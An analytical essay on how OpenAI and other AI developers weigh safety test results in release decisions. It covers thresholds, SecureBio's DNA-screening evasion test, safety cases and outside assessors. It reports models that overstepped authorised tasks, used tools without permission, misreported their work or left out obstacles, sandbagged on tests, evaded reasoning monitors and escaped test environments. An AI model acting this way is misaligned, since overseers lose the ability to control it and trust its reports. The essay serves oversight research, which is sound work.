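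Alert fatigue may arise because people have too much to process or because they grow used to an alert they see repeatedly (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017, *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*). *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* cites research in which clinicians' acceptance of alerts fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a visit. However, *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* reports that there is little evidence on how strongly the number of alarms affects fatigue, and no agreed way to measure fatigue.

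A release committee that meets a few times a year won't hear 187 alarms a day, so it is unlikely to grow numb as nurses do, but it could still learn that its alarms are usually wrong. If 10% of models are dangerous, about 80% of the models that the any-alarm rule stops would be safe, compared with just over half under the two-alarm rule. If one in five dangerous models looks safe, the any-alarm rule catches 89% of dangerous models and the two-alarm rule catches 82%. The any-alarm rule would lose this advantage if reviewers overruled 8% of its correct alarms and always obeyed the two-alarm rule. Staff who watch automated monitors of a deployed model are in a position much more like the nurses'.

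### Choosing the rule after seeing the results

Reviewers who know the results can nearly always find a reasonable-sounding rule that gives the answer they want. Suppose three rules would each release 10% of dangerous models, and their mistakes are independent. If the reviewers release a model whenever at least one rule allows it, they will release 27% of dangerous models. Repeating a test has a similar effect. A test that catches 60% of dangerous models catches only 36% if the developer reruns it once after each failure and accepts a pass, assuming the two runs are independent.

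This can happen without any bad intent. The Belgian researchers had developed their own score for frail patients and planned to raise an alert at a total of 4 or when any single sign scored 3. That rule produced 1,291 alerts, 25% of which came before a deterioration. They then raised the threshold to a total of 5, dropped the single-sign trigger, and recommended this new rule. It produced 459 alerts, 50% of which came before a deterioration, but detection fell from 52% to 36%. Baeyens and colleagues report this openly and say that better-staffed hospitals might reasonably prefer the original rule. But they chose the new rule and measured its performance on the same patients, so it may do somewhat worse on others.

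A developer has a motive to adjust the rule, because a launch may depend on it. Before anyone runs the tests, the reviewers should write down the limits, the weights, which results can stop a release on their own, and what happens if a test breaks or somebody wants to repeat it. If they later find a real fault in a test and correct the rule because of it, they should also apply the corrected rule to earlier models and see which of those decisions it would have changed.

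## How AI developers reach a release decision

OpenAI fixes part of its decision rule before testing begins and leaves the rest to the people who read the results. On 28 September 2026 it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, but seven weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

### From test scores to a capability level

Most of the written rules are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It covers three kinds of capability that could lead to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Each has two thresholds. A model at the *High* threshold would significantly increase an existing risk, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model at the *Critical* threshold could create a new kind of threat, and OpenAI needs safeguards even while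 developing it.

OpenAI defines its thresholds by descriptions rather than by scores. For example, a model is High in biology if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. To assess a model, OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold" chosen in advance. It can then order slower investigations, such as laboratory studies or attacks by specialists. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can decide that the model has crossed a threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for more evidence.

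The committee makes what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence, including how sound the tests are, rather than applying a formula. A score above its indicative threshold isn't conclusive, but if all the automated scores stay below their thresholds, the committee may stop there. This staged testing has the weakness described earlier: a model that deliberately does badly on the automated tests might never reach the later ones. As partial protection, OpenAI tests versions of the model that almost never refuse and treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do. If a model underperforms deliberately, OpenAI plans to find a way around that or assume a cautious upper limit on its capabilities.

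OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that it was. It did so with GPT-6 Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it had concluded the night before, from expert assessments and a few days of test results, that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities.

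The phrase "cannot rule out" sets a probability threshold without giving a number. Two committee members could both put the chance that a model is Critical at 5% and still disagree about whether that is low enough, because they may differ on how bad it would be to miss a Critical model compared with labelling a model Critical when it isn't.

Some of the thresholds contain an explicit aggregation rule. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. Since either condition is enough, this works like an any-alarm rule, though reviewers still have to decide how many systems count as "many".

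The most measurable condition is in the self-improvement category. A model is Critical if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator because it could confirm it only after those months had passed. It lists a superhuman AI researcher as the leading indicator.

### Which tests count

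OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) sorts its capability tests by purpose. The biology chapter has one section for tests used to assess the High threshold, another for the Critical threshold, and a third for "additional informational assessments". The chapters on cybersecurity and self-improvement also keep informational tests separate. This sorting should reduce the risk of dilution because readers can tell which results are supposed to bear on the threshold, but it doesn't determine how much each of those results should count.

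The blogger thezvi, Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's findings:

| Capability | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Critical |
| Biological and chemical | High | High |
| AI self-improvement | High | below High |

Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that reaches High for self-improvement. Mowshowitz gives the company credit for admitting this. He doubts that either model is Critical in biology but isn't confident, partly because the models might be hiding what they can do.

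The cybersecurity finding is hard to check against OpenAI's April 2025 framework. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. But the framework doesn't contain such a standard, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol have its strongest safeguards yet, which may well be true, but this compares them with earlier safeguards, not with a required level.

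Other results in the card affect how much reviewers can trust the tests. Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Mowshowitz argues that equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become more misleading as models improve. A fixed formula would not account for this unless it included a discount for evaluation awareness. A committee can apply such a discount, but would have to guess its size.

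### How an outside finding changed a model

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) is a good example of a signal that feeds into a release decision. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, tested several versions of Astra before release. In one test, SecureBio asks an AI agent to evade the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders.

OpenAI trains the model to refuse such requests and uses separate programs, called classifiers, to block them. With the classifiers switched off, the first version of Astra refused only 2.1% of the requests, although earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. After SecureBio told OpenAI about this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused 100% of the requests. Every version with the full safeguards had also refused them all.

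An average over the complete system would have hidden the model's fault, because the classifiers stopped everything the model let through. SecureBio found the fault by testing the model without the classifiers. The model's own safeguards matter because users can sometimes trick classifiers, and OpenAI can switch them off for trusted customers. The retest is weaker evidence than the original finding because OpenAI knew by then which test the model had failed. A retest with new requests would be more convincing.

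SecureBio's capability results were mixed.

| Test | Change from GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Virology questions, original and updated versions | up about 3 percentage points on both |
| Questions on human pathogens | up modestly |
| Molecular biology questions | down |
| Highly specialised biology questions | down |
| Evading DNA screening, all safeguards removed | down from 72.8% to 69.8% |

SecureBio concluded that there was no distinct step change in capability, which seems fair. Counting how many scores rose and fell wouldn't have helped much, since the two virology tests overlap. A test can also stop being useful once models score far above its expert baseline. Astra scored about 61% on the original virology test, where the expert baseline is 21.6%. A few more points would be weak evidence that the model could help an expert create a new kind of threat, which is one of the conditions for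 Critical.

### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of two findings. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back and, in some tests, didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that it used external tools and services without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation or on disclosure.

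Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* says that the model could complete challenging tasks from start to finish without human help. OpenAI didn't let this capability make up for the two failings, which in this case worked as vetoes. But Jain also described a trade-off, because a model that always stays within its instructions may give up too easily when it meets an obstacle. Setting a limit on staying within instructions therefore involves a judgement about persistence, and vice versa.

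Neither failing is one of the framework's three capability categories. The closest written criteria are in its examples of safeguards against a misaligned model. These include possible claims that the model consistently follows instructions and that it shows "sufficiently minimal" signs of deception, but the framework gives no numerical threshold for either.

None of the three news reports gives a test score, a limit, or the advisory group's recommendation, so the decision is difficult to compare with the next one. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work, which sounds related to one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. Perhaps the omissions were much rarer or less serious than in GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI could show this by publishing both models' results on the same tests.

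Developers normally publish a system card when they release a model, so the public gets a long report on a model that passes and a few sentences on one that fails. Outsiders need both kinds of case to work out OpenAI's actual rule. They face a problem similar to the developer's in the selective-labels example, where it could observe outcomes only for the models it released.

The timing makes the rule even harder to infer. OpenAI shelved the model after weeks of reports that its agents had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' websites. Reviewers may have reasonably taken those incidents as evidence that trouble was more common than they had thought. OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid more bad publicity. Either reason would lead to the same decision. When OpenAI announced the decision, it hadn't yet found the cause of the model's faults, but it planned to investigate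 and to build later GPT-6 models from the same base model.

### From recommendation to signature

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. OpenAI's leaders also appoint the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who has the final say within the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

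Research on pooling estimates would suggest having members write down separate probabilities before they talk, but the framework doesn't include this step. Members who were appointed by the same people and read the same report may also make the same errors. OpenAI can bring in independent experts to comment on the evidence, but it doesn't have to.

| Question | Written rule | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
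| Does an automated score need attention? | a limit chosen in advance | how much the score should count |
| Has the model crossed a capability threshold? | for some thresholds, any one of several conditions is enough | whether the evidence meets a condition |
| Are the safeguards sufficient? | every plausible known route to severe harm needs at least one supporting claim | how strong the claim must be |
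| Is the total risk across categories acceptable? | none | everything |
| Should OpenAI release the model? | who decides, and who can reverse it | how far to follow the recommendation |

OpenAI has written rules for which questions to ask and who answers them, but few for how to combine the evidence on each question. Its rule for total risk is empty, a gap that the review of frontier risk management found across developers. Under these rules, a model that falls just short of High in all three categories would need no High-level safeguards, even if the three risks together exceeded one High risk.

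Under one of its written rules, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first find that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, say publicly that it is doing so, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The reasoning is that a safeguard prevents less harm if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. However, several developers could each cite another's release to justify weakening their safeguards, until all of them are weaker, although the requirement to stay stronger than the rival limits this.

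OpenAI has added more stages since July 2026, when its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model now passes through research, internal use by employees, and external release, and needs a safety review before moving to the next stage. In the research stage, OpenAI relies mostly on isolating and monitoring the model because it isn't yet sure how the model behaves. In later stages, it relies more on the model's alignment. A test result that is good enough for one stage may therefore not be good enough for the next. OpenAI says these decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so it is unclear how often this happens.

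The incident report led OpenAI to change its process, as well as giving it another signal to weigh. OpenAI decided not to rely on isolation alone and to train its most advanced models without live internet access.

Other developers' policies are similar in outline to OpenAI's. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests, efforts to measure a model's full capability, and internal and external oversight. Some of the resemblance is deliberate. OpenAI says that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing risks to track. METR also stresses that each policy is different, so OpenAI's mix of rules and judgement may not be typical.

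### Deciding that a risk is acceptable

Under European rules, developers also judge more formally whether the risk that remains after all the safeguards is acceptable. OpenAI's governance framework is the public summary of how the company makes this judgement under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework also covers a Californian law on frontier AI.

As OpenAI describes the process, it identifies four *systemic risks*: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. It sorts models into tiers by what they can do, then considers how likely and how large the remaining harm is, leaving a safety margin for uncertainty. If the risk is too high, OpenAI doesn't release the model unless it adds enough safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, it writes down why, including foreseeable conditions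 that would invalidate that reasoning.

This last duty helps reviewers combine evidence. Suppose the fictional reviewers accept a model's hacking ability because only vetted customers can use the model. They would have to record that this justification would no longer hold if the model were opened to everyone. A later reviewer could then tell which decision to revisit without going through all twelve tests again.

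OpenAI must also update its report to regulators if something materially undermines the reasoning, such as a serious incident or further training that changes what the model can do. It reconsiders its most capable models every six months in any case. It doesn't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it will release a better model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one.

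The process is much less exact than the word "tier" suggests. In cybersecurity, the top two tiers repeat the descriptions of High and Critical almost word for word. For loss of control, OpenAI calls its tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. It has no tiers for manipulation, because it thinks monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand. That may be right, but a release decision can then include very little evidence about manipulation, one of the four risks.

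OpenAI's two documents also differ in the size of the harms they cover. In one, systemic risk includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident, while the Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model could therefore pose an unacceptable risk under the first document without coming near the harms covered by the second. Reviewers who estimate "the probability of severe harm" need to know which definition they are using.

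### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its author starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, attaches evidence to each, and records the doubts that remain. A safety case can combine signals without putting them on one scale, because each signal bears on a particular claim in the argument.

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The company wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any run that trains a frontier model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. It called full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of capability brings complex behaviour that aviation and nuclear engineers don't face. By November it listed safety cases among the processes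 it had introduced.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that the research organisation Apollo Research will assess four claims about whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. The evidence and doubts in this table illustrate how a safety case might treat these claims.

| Claim | Possible evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | training data and records of changes | nobody may notice a subtle incentive |
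| Strong tests do not bring it out | results of tests and attacks by specialists | the model may recognise the tests |
| Models have not tried it during internal use | monitoring records | attempts may have gone unnoticed |
| Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it | trials in which models try to evade monitors | a model may keep the reasoning out of its written notes |

Writing the claims out shows that the third depends on the fourth. Suppose one model in ten is subversive, and a subversive model has a 90% chance of attempting subversion during internal use. If monitors would catch 90% of these attempts and never give false alarms, a clean record lowers the probability of subversion from 10% to 2.1%. If they would catch only 30%, it falls only to 7.5%. So the finding that GPT-6.2 Astra can evade some monitors should also reduce reviewers' confidence in its clean records. Reviewers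 could easily miss this connection in a list of separate test results.

### Putting numbers on the argument

A reviewer could give each claim a probability and calculate how likely the whole argument is to hold. The result depends on how the claims relate to each other.

If the main claim requires four smaller claims to be true, and each has a 95% probability, the probability that all four are true is 81% if they are independent, and between 80% and 95% whatever the dependence between them. Dependence matters much more when a developer relies on several safeguards, any one of which would prevent the harm. Three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail in 0.1% of cases if their failures were independent, but in 10% if they always failed together.

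Suppose there is a 2% chance that something, such as a new way of disguising requests, defeats all three safeguards at once, and that each still fails 10% of the time overall. The chance that all three fail is then about 2%, twenty times what it would be if they failed independently. OpenAI says it uses several layers of protection so that others can help if one fails. That is sensible, but the number of layers is a poor guide to how much protection they provide.

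Reviewers can also use the numbers to decide where to spend their time. Halving each safeguard's failure rate to 5% leaves the chance of a joint failure at about 2% if the shared weakness is unchanged, while halving the chance of the shared weakness reduces it to about 1%. Making the shared weakness less likely therefore helps more, and this conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures, which nobody knows.

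There are good reasons to distrust such calculations as measures of confidence.

- The inputs are opinions about events with almost no record, so nobody can check their calibration.
- The argument covers only the routes to harm that its authors thought of. The framework's own standard mentions "plausible known" routes, and a probability attached to each of those says nothing about the others.
- Somebody who wants a release can adjust several inputs slightly until the total is acceptable, and each adjustment will look reasonable.
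- The argument itself may be wrong. If a safety case puts the chance of harm at 0.1%, but there is a 2% chance of a serious mistake that would leave the chance at 10%, the overall figure is about 0.3%. Most of that comes from the possible mistake, so more evidence for the claims inside the argument would hardly reduce it.

The last problem applies equally to arguments without numbers, where it is harder to see. It seems better to calculate a range under different assumptions about dependence than to give one figure or none. If the decision is the same across the range, the reviewers don't need to agree on the inputs. If it changes, they know which assumption to investigate.

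### Letting outsiders examine the argument

An outsider has less reason than the developer to overlook a weak claim. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside the company. GPT-6.2 Astra came out the next day, so work under these agreements can't have informed that release.

The four organisations will use different evidence. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training. These differences should make all four less likely to make the same mistake. However, they all depend on OpenAI for access, so something the company doesn't show them could mislead them all.

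Apollo has a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask it to remove a finding for being unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

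Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of a promise that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September. Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. The assessors instead receive some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. This is a limitation for a safety case, because the most useful outside assessor is one who finds a route to harm that nobody listed, and she may not know in advance which records she needs.

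### How much there is to read, and how long reviewers have

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra has 47 numbered headings before the chapter on dangerous capabilities, which starts on page 71. The chapter on whether monitors can follow the model's reasoning is 28 pages long. The GPT-6.2 card instead has the capability assessment as its second chapter, before the chapters on behaviour and alignment, so readers learn what OpenAI decided about the thresholds before they reach most of the other results.

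Mowshowitz remarks that much of a system card is there in case something goes wrong, and looks as one would expect. Those pages may help someone investigate a later incident, but they are unlikely to change a release decision. The advisory group works from a separate Capabilities Report, so the length of the public card is only a rough guide to how much the group has to read. The framework lets the group ask for more evidence but has no rule for leaving any out.

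Time may be scarcer than attention. SecureBio's dates allow an unusually exact reconstruction.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio gets access | 0 |
| 30 October | it delivers preliminary findings | 4 |
| 6 November | it receives updated versions of the model | 11 |
| 13 November | it delivers its final report | 18 |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model | 22 |

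OpenAI had four days with the final report, including a weekend. It already knew of the most serious finding and had responded to it, so the short interval may not have mattered, though it would have if the final week of testing had uncovered a new fault. The preliminary findings were probably more useful than the final report, because they arrived while OpenAI could still change the model and SecureBio could still test the change.

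In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI employees lacked the time to complete tests properly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published the same month, argues that more frequent releases require automated tests that can keep up, with occasional slower investigations to check them. Automation shortens testing, but the committee still needs time to interpret the results. The framework has a fast track for urgent risks but sets no minimum period for an ordinary review.
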